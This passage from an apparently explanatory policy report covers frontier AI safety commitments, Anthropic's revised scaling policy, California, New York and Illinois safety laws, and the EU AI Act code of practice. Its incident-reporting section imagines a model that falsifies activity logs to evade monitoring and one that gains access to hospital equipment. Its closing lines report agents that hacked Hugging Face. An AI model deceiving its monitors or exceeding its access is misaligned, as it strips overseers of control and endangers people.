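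Two of the index's findings do relate to the Seoul promises. Z.ai, which signed under its earlier name, Zhipu.ai, had still not published a safety framework more than a year after the deadline. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own if their models came close to a danger limit.

### Two promises under competitive pressure

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to users on March 25, 2025, but did not publish a model card, the document that summarizes a model's abilities and safety tests, until April 16. Google said this was because the March version was experimental. That August, dozens of British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises. It is hard to judge whether Google broke its promises, because neither the White House nor the Seoul texts specified how soon a company must publish its results. But for three weeks,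 people used a leading model without being able to read how Google had tested it. If a company can avoid the duty to report by calling a release experimental, the promise is weakest when competitors are racing to release new models.

Anthropic changed a more important promise. The first version of its policy, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*, "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if the company's models advanced faster than its safety measures. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which separates what the company will do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Version 3.0 keeps the existing protections against biological and chemical weapons as firm promises, but not the general promise to pause.

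The current text still commits Anthropic to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. Anthropic uses this term for models that could replace all of its researchers and engineers at a competitive cost, or help to double the pace of AI progress. It will delay such a model if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, but only for as long as it keeps a significant lead. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has strong safety measures and its own measures are worse.

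Suppose Anthropic and one careless rival are both about to build highly capable models. Anthropic has no clear lead, so the first commitment does not apply. The rival lacks strong safety measures, so the second does not apply either. The commitments therefore allow Anthropic to go ahead in the situation where pausing alone would set it back the most. Anthropic has written that it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too, but it has not promised one.

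The old promise was also less firm than it seemed. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organization GovAI, Williams and Freund point to an escape clause in a footnote. In the 2023 version it applied only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protection, though Anthropic would then have had to make the case for regulation to the US government. The old policy started with strict requirements that Anthropic could relax if others were careless, while the new one starts with weaker requirements that Anthropic tightens if others tighten theirs or if it has a clear lead.

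Anthropic's main reason is that competing developers face a prisoner's dilemma. It also argues that pausing alone could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *TIME* that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", according to Futurism.

Anthropic's other reasons were that ambiguous test results made it hard to persuade anyone else to act, that Washington had turned against regulation, and that one company might be unable to provide some of the future safeguards alone. The strictest security level described by the research organization RAND, for example, would probably require help from national security agencies. Williams and Freund add that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, because admitting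 it could trigger expensive safeguards or a pause.

Critics replied that a promise is worth little if the company drops it before having to act on it. Anthropic writes that the situation it fears, in which it pauses while careless rivals move ahead, has not yet arisen. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes the company as giving up on hard commitments and relying instead on arguments that it finds reasonable. Mowshowitz nevertheless preferred an open retreat to silently breaking the promise. Chris Painter, who directs METR, a nonprofit that assesses AI risks, liked the new reporting requirements but warned of a "frog-boiling" effect, according to Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge*. He worried that without a fixed line, a company could justify one small step after another until it had accepted a danger it would once have refused.

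Williams and Freund objected instead that if the problem is that no company can slow down alone, Anthropic should have been pushing harder for laws that bind everyone. Amodei called for legal speed limits later that year. On balance, Williams and Freund preferred the revision to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep, but they worried that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own policies without adding anything in return.

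In place of the pause, Anthropic promised a detailed risk report every three to six months, with outside review in some cases. An early review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of July 15 was low, but considered it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had not itself concluded. Under the new policy, such a finding does not by itself require the company to pause. Anthropic gave METR extensive private data and could redact non-public information from the review, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything.

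### Do voluntary promises last only while they are cheap?

The best argument for voluntary commitments is that governments can get them quickly. Seven companies signed the White House's commitments about two months after the Senate's May 2023 hearing, while Congress never created the agency that Altman proposed there. The White House reached another voluntary accord in 2026, on superintelligence.

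Voluntary commitments are also easier to correct than laws. Anthropic revised its policy eight times in less than three years, sometimes because it had chosen the wrong thing to measure. The first version required stricter safeguards for models that could copy themselves and survive on their own, but by October 2024 the company had decided that the ability it had described did not justify them. A law written in 2023 might have kept that requirement for years, but the flexibility of a voluntary policy also allowed Anthropic to drop the pause.

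Promises can spread to other companies and eventually become law. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted frameworks similar to Anthropic's within months, and eleven companies had done so by early 2026. California, New York and the European Union later drew on these frameworks when they began to require developers to publish safety plans. Amodei attributes part of this spread to competition for staff. He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice made them choose Anthropic, and says that after a few such messages, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He is describing his own company's influence, but the mechanism is plausible when a practice is easy to adopt and skilled researchers are scarce.

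The record also fits the suspicion that companies keep the promises that demand least of them. All 16 White House signatories described what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Far fewer showed that they protected their model weights or paid outsiders to find flaws. The need for secrecy explains some of the gap for weights but not for rewards, which work better when more people know about them. Anthropic's account of its own policy also fits this suspicion. It wrote that it had been able to introduce the 2025 safeguards alone "at reasonable costs", but that this might not remain true for more capable models. Before it faced those higher costs, it gave up its promise to pause. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded from the Future of Life Institute's findings that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments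 had a durable replacement.

In an exception to this pattern, Anthropic announced on November 30, 2026, that it was postponing its newest model by six weeks to improve its safeguards, and Amodei said the delay could last longer, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). A company that has not firmly promised to pause can evidently choose to wait even when waiting puts it at some disadvantage. But six weeks is short, and a delay is easier for a company near the front of the race. Other companies and governments also cannot base their plans on restraint that Anthropic is free to end whenever it likes.

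It is harder to tell whether the promises changed what companies did. Many companies already red-teamed their models before July 2023, so a high score may reflect habits they would have kept anyway. Wang and colleagues propose that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, explaining what they did to keep it and what they would not have done otherwise. The White House did not ask for such reports in 2023, and it would now be hard to work out what each company would have done without the promises.

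## California's vetoed safety bill and the state transparency laws that followed

In February 2024 State Senator Scott Wiener introduced a California bill, SB 1047, that would have required developers of the largest AI models to test them for safety. Companies that had voluntarily promised such testing disagreed about whether a state should enforce it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September and signed a much weaker law, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York and Illinois then passed laws that reuse much of SB 53's text.

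### What SB 1047 would have required

The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), covered models whose training used more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion) and cost more than $100 million. It also covered models made by fine-tuning a covered model (training it further on new data) with at least 3 × 10^25 operations and at a cost of more than $10 million. From 2027 a state agency could have changed the computing thresholds but not the dollar thresholds, so cheaper projects would have stayed exempt.

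Before training began, the developer would have had to protect the model against theft and misuse, make sure it could shut the model down quickly, and write a safety protocol. The protocol had to explain how the developer would test for dangerous abilities and when it would order a shutdown, in enough detail for an outsider to check whether the developer had followed it. The public would have seen a redacted version, and the state's Attorney General could have asked for the full one.

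A full shutdown meant stopping training and switching off every copy the developer controlled. The requirement did not cover copies that other people had downloaded, which mattered to companies such as Meta that let anyone download their models' weights. The developer would also have had to consider whether a sudden shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. No official would have had the power to shut a model down directly, although the Attorney General could have asked a court to stop a violation.

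The vetoed bill would have required a developer, before releasing a model or putting it to use internally, to assess whether the model could cause or help to cause a "critical harm", and to keep records that would let outsiders repeat the tests. Critical harm included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also included mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from an AI that acted with little supervision and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Harm from information that an ordinary person could find elsewhere did not count. The bill would have banned the developer from releasing the model if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remained, and none of the state laws that followed contains such a ban.

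The bill would have held developers liable for a disaster only if they had failed to take reasonable care. To decide that, a court would have considered how good the developer's safety protocol was, whether the developer had followed it, and how the developer compared with others making similar models. If a violation caused death, injury or property damage, or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and up to 30% for a later violation. For a model with $100 million in computing costs, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million. Courts could also have awarded damages. The bill would have required developers to undergo yearly independent audits from 2026 and report safety incidents within 72 hours, and it would have protected whistleblowers.

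### The letters for and against SB 1047

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to Wiener on August 21, 2024, that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Kwon argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models because their risks concerned national security. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticized any provision of the bill, and that leaving the state would not help a company that still did business there. Altman had also asked for federal rules in 2023, so OpenAI was consistent about who should regulate. But Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, so defeating the state bill would leave no binding rule for the time being.

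Meta objected that the bill would discourage developers from releasing models for anyone to download, since they could be liable for what other people did with them. This worry was reasonable, because the duty of care extended to modified copies, at least until someone spent enough on fine-tuning to become the responsible developer. Google also opposed the bill. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz complained that its thresholds were arbitrary and could shift, which would burden startups. The state could have changed the computing thresholds, but few startups could have spent $100 million on training one model.

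Anthropic took a middle position, offering in a letter of July 23 to support the bill if legislators amended it. It objected most to letting the state punish a company for inadequate precautions before any harm had happened, arguing that nobody yet knew which precautions worked best. It wanted companies to write their own safety plans and to be liable if a catastrophe happened and their plan had been poor. It also wanted to drop a proposed new regulator, the Frontier Model Division.

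Legislators accepted much of this in August. They dropped the division but kept a nine-member Board of Frontier Models inside an existing agency. Developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" that their models were safe. The amendments removed perjury charges for false statements to the state and limited the largest fines to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat. Against Anthropic's wishes, the Attorney General could still ask a court to intervene before a disaster.

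On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Amodei wrote to Newsom that the amended bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs, but that Anthropic was not certain. He did not ask Newsom to sign it. Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have had to comply, went further on August 26, saying that it was a tough decision but that California should probably pass the bill. In September, more than 100 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and xAI asked Newsom to sign. They argued that companies could already test whether their most powerful models could cause severe harm. Some of them worked for companies that had lobbied against the bill.

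The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia entry *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. Foley & Lardner's *California Dreamin'* (2024) notes that his concerns included which models the bill covered. Newsom argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not account for whether a system handled sensitive data, made critical decisions or operated in a high-risk setting. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

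His first objection is hard to reconcile with SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations and applies most of its duties only to companies with high revenue. A false sense of security may matter less when a law requires only disclosure, but SB 53 does not cover dangerous small models, and SB 1047 would not have covered them either.

### From safety duties to disclosure

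After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, who reported in June 2025. Their recommendations included transparency and incident reporting, according to the AI Safety Newsletter's *California's SB 53 Passes the Legislature*. Wiener wrote SB 53, which the newsletter calls a "weaker sequel" to SB 1047, to put the group's recommendations into law.

Legislators weakened even this lighter bill to answer its opponents, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). They removed independent audits, which would have started in 2030, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. They also raised the revenue threshold for the main duties from $100 million to $500 million, and let companies keep their assessments of models used internally out of public view. Anthropic supported the bill. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the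 Chamber of Progress opposed it, and the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Google and Meta, opposed it unless legislators amended it further.

In August 2025, OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with state rules if they followed the European Union's code of practice or had a testing agreement with the federal government. After he signed SB 53, OpenAI welcomed its provisions for aligning with federal rules, and Meta called it a positive step. Newsom described the law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

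New York's legislature had passed a stricter bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. It would have forbidden large developers to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that it also allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Ha's *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety* (2025), the technology industry lobbied against the bill, and Governor Kathy Hochul asked for a weaker version. Hochul signed the original in December after lawmakers agreed to amend it in the new year. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support then, but also asked for a federal law. The amendment replaced much of the text with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After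 Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). Hochul signed the amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

Illinois moved back toward stricter rules when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, which Anthropic supported, on July 6, 2026. In remarks that the Springfield Business Journal published, he said Congress and the president should be passing similar legislation but were unwilling to. The table compares the vetoed bill with the three laws.

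| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | Never | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 2028 |
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations | Over 10^26 operations |
| Revenue at which the main duties begin | None | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year | Over $500 million a year |
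| Yearly independent audit | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing a model with unreasonable risk | Yes | No | No | No |

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), one of the newer laws, requires a large developer to publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it protects unreleased weights, and how it uses outside assessors. The bill defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the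 model helps with weapons of mass destruction, carries out cyberattacks or serious crimes without human supervision, or escapes human control.

When the company releases a model, it must also summarize its assessments of these risks, the results, and the role of outside evaluators. It sends the state a confidential summary of any assessments of risks from models it uses internally, every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Smaller companies that train models above the computing threshold publish only basic facts, such as the release date and intended uses.

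SB 53 requires large developers to follow their frameworks but sets no minimum level of safety. A company may change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The law did not stop Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. SB 1047 would also have let companies revise their protocols, but its duty of reasonable care would have applied whatever the protocols contained.

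The revenue test creates another gap, because a startup that raises billions of dollars from investors but sells little could train a model above the threshold without publishing a safety framework. SB 1047 would have applied to such a startup in full. All three laws require smaller developers to report serious incidents, but only large developers can be fined for failing to report.

New York's version, the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, adds an office within the Department of Financial Services that large developers must register with and fund. The office can write further reporting rules, so New York may be able to strengthen its system without passing another law. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires large developers to hire an auditor with no financial interest in the company. The auditor sees unredacted documents and reports on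 whether the company has followed the law and its own framework. The audit can expose a company that ignores its safety plan, but a company with a weak plan could still pass.

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) warns that qualified auditors may be scarce, because financial auditors may know too little about AI safety and safety researchers may never have done an audit. But safety experts told WIRED (*Illinois Lawmakers Just Passed America's Strongest AI Safety Bill*) that the Illinois law would be the country's leading check on the power of major AI companies.

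All three states would let companies meet some or all of their duties by following an equivalent federal rule. The laws' future also depends on whether federal attempts to override them succeed. By January 1, 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions in California's law, including a compute threshold that the strongest models may not always exceed.

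### Who must learn of an incident, and when

Suppose a large developer uses a new model internally in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday, March 1, 2027, its engineers establish that the model has been falsifying activity logs to evade the company's monitoring. This did not happen during a test of such behavior, and the engineers conclude that the deception materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. It counts as a critical safety incident under all three laws, even though nobody is hurt.

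The developer must notify the new office in New York, the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and the Illinois Attorney General by 9 a.m. on Thursday, March 4. It must report to California's Office of Emergency Services by March 16.

If a developer's engineers discover that its model has gained access to hospital equipment and could kill a patient, all three states require the developer to alert an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

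The public might not hear about an incident for months, because all three laws exempt incident reports from public-records requests. California would include the incident, without naming the company, in a summary due by January 1, 2028. New York's first summary is due at the same time, and Illinois does not have to publish one until a year later.

These three laws count the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft that had not yet hurt anyone. SB 1047 would have required a report within 72 hours if the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. The gap in the three laws is a serious weakness, because a state would most need to know about the theft of a dangerous model before anyone used it.

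### The first alleged violation

Less than six weeks after SB 53 took effect, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking it, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune*. OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that it rated as a high cybersecurity risk. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework required extra safeguards to keep such a model from deceiving or sabotaging its developers. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work independently for long periods. It said it was confident it had complied with the law.

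The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny an investigation. The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* reported that Attorney General Rob Bonta was building an AI accountability program around that time, but the xAI case it described concerned sexual images, not catastrophic risk.

Before SB 53, OpenAI would have risked only criticism for departing from its framework, but now a court could decide what the framework requires. A company that expects such lawsuits has a reason to write its framework in vague terms, which might make the law's penalties easy to avoid. Only the Attorney General can sue. The fine for a single violation is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue, so bad publicity may deter companies more than the fine does.

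### Did disclosure have to come first?

Amodei defended the disclosure-first approach in his June 2026 essay. He wrote that in 2023 and 2024 it was clear that AI might eventually help people make biological weapons or escape control, but not clear how these dangers would appear or how best to test for them. He argued that a law written too early might impose pointless work and miss the worst risks, whereas disclosure would produce evidence that legislators could then use to write precise rules. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes SB 53 as a way to build evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

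Anthropic's repeated corrections to its own safety policy support part of this argument. Amodei warned that under a fixed list of requirements, 95% of a company's compliance work could go to requirements that hardly matter.

But SB 1047 let each developer choose its own tests and required reasonable care, a standard that can change as knowledge improves. The dangers it named were also close to the four Amodei proposed regulating two years later, in 2026. Only automated AI research has no obvious counterpart in the bill. Amodei had already asked Congress for mandatory safety tests in 2023.

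By 2026, Amodei wanted mandatory testing and a government power to block releases, citing mainly the hacking ability of Claude Mythos. The danger had become easier to see, but the science of testing was still weak, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests showed. Tests had not clearly become good enough to settle whether a model was safe, so if their uncertainty was a reason to wait in 2024, it still was in 2026.

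The case for stricter rules also did not come mainly from the new disclosure laws. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed what Mythos could do. When Amodei published his essay, only California's law was in force, and the state's first summary of incident reports was more than six months away. Developers had begun to publish the required frameworks and risk summaries, but many had been publishing similar documents voluntarily for years.

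Amodei also gave a political reason, writing that disclosure laws and similar measures were not enough but "felt like all that was possible". Newsom's veto and the concessions in SB 53 support this view. But legislators in both California and New York had passed stricter bills, so the obstacle was the governors and the companies that lobbied them. A clear endorsement from Anthropic would also have given Newsom more reason to sign than its lukewarm letter did, though nobody can show that it would have changed his mind. Illinois is the best evidence that disclosure can lead to stronger rules, since it took California's text and added audits within a year.

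The reply that waiting delayed protection is therefore persuasive for some parts of SB 1047. If Newsom had signed it, most of its duties would have begun in January 2025 and its audits in 2026. Instead, California required safety frameworks from January 2026, the first mandatory audits will come in Illinois in 2028, and none of the three states forbids a developer to release a model that poses an unreasonable risk. The effect of this delay is harder to judge, because nobody has identified a release that SB 1047 would clearly have stopped, and courts might have taken years to decide what reasonable care meant. The lack of audits is a clearer loss, because a first round in 2026 would have given legislators independent evidence about how developers manage these risks. Supporters of disclosure had said they needed such evidence before writing stricter rules.

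## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024, two months before Newsom vetoed SB 1047. The duties it places on makers of general-purpose models took effect a year later, so the EU had binding rules for frontier developers before any US state did. The Act describes those duties only broadly, and a voluntary code of practice details one way to fulfill them.

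### What the Act requires, and of which models

Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. Companies whose models pose "systemic risk" have further duties. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 55*, an annotated copy of the relevant provision, defines this as a risk specific to the most capable models that could significantly affect the EU market. The risk may come from how widely people use a model, or from harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

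The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. A company can argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, and can change the threshold without a new law, so a developer cannot count on escaping the rules by training more efficiently. Unlike California's law, the Act has no revenue test.

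Hogan Lovells' *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models* (2024) lists four extra duties for these models. The company must evaluate the model (including by red-teaming it), assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and adequately protect the model against theft and attack. The list does not specify how much testing is enough or what level of risk is unacceptable.

### How the code turns duties into steps

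Suppose a company plans a training run of 3 × 10^25 operations. Under the Act, it must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the run will cross the threshold. If it has signed the code, it then has four weeks to complete a safety framework, much like the ones companies had already published voluntarily. The framework must cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The company must also look for other systemic risks, such as threats to fundamental rights.

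For each risk, the company defines levels of danger and the safeguards that each level requires. It then tests the model, normally with the help of independent evaluators, and leaves a margin for error. If it finds the risk unacceptable, it must reduce the risk before going ahead. By the time it releases the model, it must normally give the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these companies, a report on its tests and why it considers the model safe enough.

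Under the code, a company still chooses the danger levels, as Anthropic does in its policy, but it must explain its choices to a regulator that can demand changes or take the model off the market.

The code also treats stolen models more strictly than the American state laws do. A signatory must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights, within five days, even if nobody has been hurt. Its publication requirements are weaker, because signatories have to publish only summaries of their frameworks and reports, and only where publication would help to reduce systemic risk.

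Signing the code does not prove that a company complies with the Act. Under the Act, only following a harmonized standard, a technical norm recognized by the EU, creates a legal presumption of compliance. As of October 2026, the Commission had not requested any such standards for general-purpose models, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, since updated), a briefing by its research service. Signatories can expect less paperwork and more trust from the Commission. Companies that refuse to sign must demonstrate what the Act calls "alternative adequate means" of compliance.

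### What OpenAI told Brussels and Washington

The Commission's 2021 proposal regulated AI mainly according to how it is used. Software for hiring or border control, for example, would count as "high-risk" and face strict requirements. In 2022, EU governments and members of the European Parliament considered putting general-purpose systems in the same category, because customers could use them for almost anything.

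OpenAI objected in a seven-page paper sent to EU officials that September. It wrote, "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," but conceded that customers might put the model to high-risk uses. *OpenAI Lobbied E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023), a report for *TIME*, made the paper public in June 2023. eDiscovery Today (2023) noted that Microsoft and Google had also lobbied to put the burden on companies that apply AI to high-risk purposes.

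The text that Parliament approved that month did not treat general-purpose systems as inherently high-risk. It created a separate category with fewer requirements for "foundation models", the large models on which other companies build products. Digital Watch's *OpenAI's lobbying efforts* concludes that OpenAI succeeded and encouraged the new category. The outcome matches what OpenAI wanted, but two much larger companies made the same argument, so nobody can tell how much OpenAI's paper influenced it.

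In May 2023, eight days after asking the US Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's law but might stop operating in Europe if it could not. He told Reuters that the draft amounted to over-regulation. After European politicians protested, he said OpenAI had no plans to leave.

The two positions can be reconciled, because Altman wanted licenses for far more capable future systems, whereas the EU's draft would have imposed duties on products that OpenAI was already selling. But in Brussels OpenAI argued that the risk lay in how customers used a model, while in Washington Altman proposed regulating the model itself. OpenAI's Brussels argument was close to the one IBM's Christina Montgomery made against Altman's licensing plan at the Senate hearing. Altman's plan was the stricter proposal, but it was less likely to affect OpenAI soon,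 since no bill to create the licensing agency was close to passing.

Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said that in the 2022 paper OpenAI was in effect telling officials to "trust us to self-regulate", according to International Business Times. OpenAI replied that policymakers had asked for its comments, which explains why it wrote the paper but does not answer Leufer's criticism.

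### The resistance of France, Germany and Mistral

In November 2023, with negotiations nearly over, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models. They proposed that developers write codes of conduct and publish basic information about their models, with no penalties at first. France and Germany each had a promising developer, Mistral and Aleph Alpha respectively. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, argued that the EU should regulate products and uses instead of the underlying models. Cédric O, an adviser to Mistral and a shareholder in it, had been France's minister for digital affairs.

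Negotiators reached a compromise that December. All developers would have to meet basic transparency requirements, and the heavier duties would apply to models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a threshold that probably only GPT-4 and perhaps Google's Gemini exceeded at the time. The compromise kept the three governments' idea of a code, but as a way to comply with binding duties rather than as pure self-regulation.

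They had argued partly that lighter rules would give European companies a chance against American ones. In February 2024, soon after the governments approved the final text, Microsoft announced a partnership with Mistral that included a small investment. Some members of Parliament then asked whether Mistral's lobbying had also served an American company. The investment does not show that Microsoft was behind the lobbying, and Mistral, as a young company, had its own reasons to want lighter rules.

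### Who had a say in the code

The Commission appointed independent experts to write the code, including Yoshua Bengio, who had signed both the pause letter and the extinction statement in 2023. The process had nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill (2025) in *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They included companies, academics and civil society groups, and they commented on three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025.

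Participants did not have equal access. In April 2025 the watchdogs Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl complained that model developers could attend special workshops with the experts, while civil society groups had far fewer chances to discuss the text. The Commission had a practical reason to consult developers separately, because they knew which tests were feasible and would have to carry them out. But developers also had the most to gain from weaker wording, and other participants could not rebut arguments made in meetings they did not attend.

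Critics also objected that the third draft made it optional to assess some risks, including large-scale discrimination. The final code requires companies to consider risks to fundamental rights, but it covers the four dangers it names in the most detail. That emphasis is closer to what critics of the extinction warnings had feared than anything at the 2023 Senate hearing.

Companies complained about the burden of the rules. Meta's policy chief, Joel Kaplan, called the draft code's requirements unworkable in February 2025. In July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked the EU to postpone major parts of the AI Act for two years. US Vice President JD Vance had warned against excessive regulation at a summit in Paris in February, and in April the US mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to oppose the code. The Commission published the final code on July 10,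 about two months late, and did not postpone the duties that began in August.

### Who signed and who refused

The European Commission lists 21 companies as full signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Google signed but warned that the code could slow the release of new models in Europe and expose trade secrets. Mistral signed despite having asked for a delay.

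Meta refused to sign the code. Kaplan said it created legal uncertainty, went far beyond the Act, and would hold back the development of frontier models in Europe. Meta must still fulfill the Act's duties and show the Commission how it does so, but it has not committed to the code's particular procedures.

Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which covers catastrophic risks. It said the rest of the code, which sets rules on training data and documentation for ordinary products, was harmful to innovation, and it called the copyright provisions overreach. No major Chinese developer had signed as of January 2026, according to the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

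In March 2025, OpenAI asked the White House to shield developers from state AI laws. In July it announced that it would sign the EU's code, and in August it asked Governor Newsom to accept the code as a substitute for California's own rules. These requests are consistent, because a single standard is cheaper to follow than several. The August request also shows that OpenAI was willing to cite a European rule in the United States when that might exempt it from state requirements.

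### What the Digital Omnibus changed

The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since July 27, 2026, amended the EU's AI Act. It postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, by 16 months to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, by 12 months to August 2028. The text of the law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026), attributes the delay partly to late technical standards and to member states that had not set up the necessary authorities.

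The Omnibus did not delay the duties for general-purpose models. The European companies that had asked for a two-year delay got most of it for high-risk uses but none for frontier models. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office sole responsibility, with some exceptions, for AI products built on a model from the same company or corporate group. If American pressure was meant to weaken the rules on frontier models, it had not succeeded by then.

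People harmed by biased hiring software must wait longer for protection, while the rules on catastrophic risk went ahead on schedule. The missing standards explain this difference more directly than distraction does, because frontier developers could follow the code in the meantime, though the result looks like what critics warned about in 2023. The Omnibus also banned AI systems made to produce sexual images of people without their consent or images of child sexual abuse, from December 2, 2026.

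The legal scholar Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are mostly cosmetic and that the Act still requires too much of high-risk systems.

### Enforcement since August 2026

On August 2, 2026, the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. It can also restrict a model's sale or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide yearly sales or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with €20 billion in sales could be fined up to €600 million, compared with at most $1 million per violation in California. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

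The Commission may find it hard to use these powers well. Days before they took effect, its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). In a November letter summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), several nonprofits and researchers, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, warned EU leaders that the strictest duties still depended on what companies reported about themselves. They asked the EU to build the capacity to check those reports.

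The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how developers prevented people or AI from stealing their models, how much access they gave outside evaluators, and how they monitored models after release. A company that ignores a request can receive a second one and then a fine, as Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* explains. More than 30 companies also received questions about copyright.

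The first major test concerns that summer's attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, and cybersecurity tests in which Anthropic's Claude entered the systems of three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the OpenAI incident from a company blog post (高, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 2026). But Commission officials told Reuters that both companies had informed them before going public (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*).

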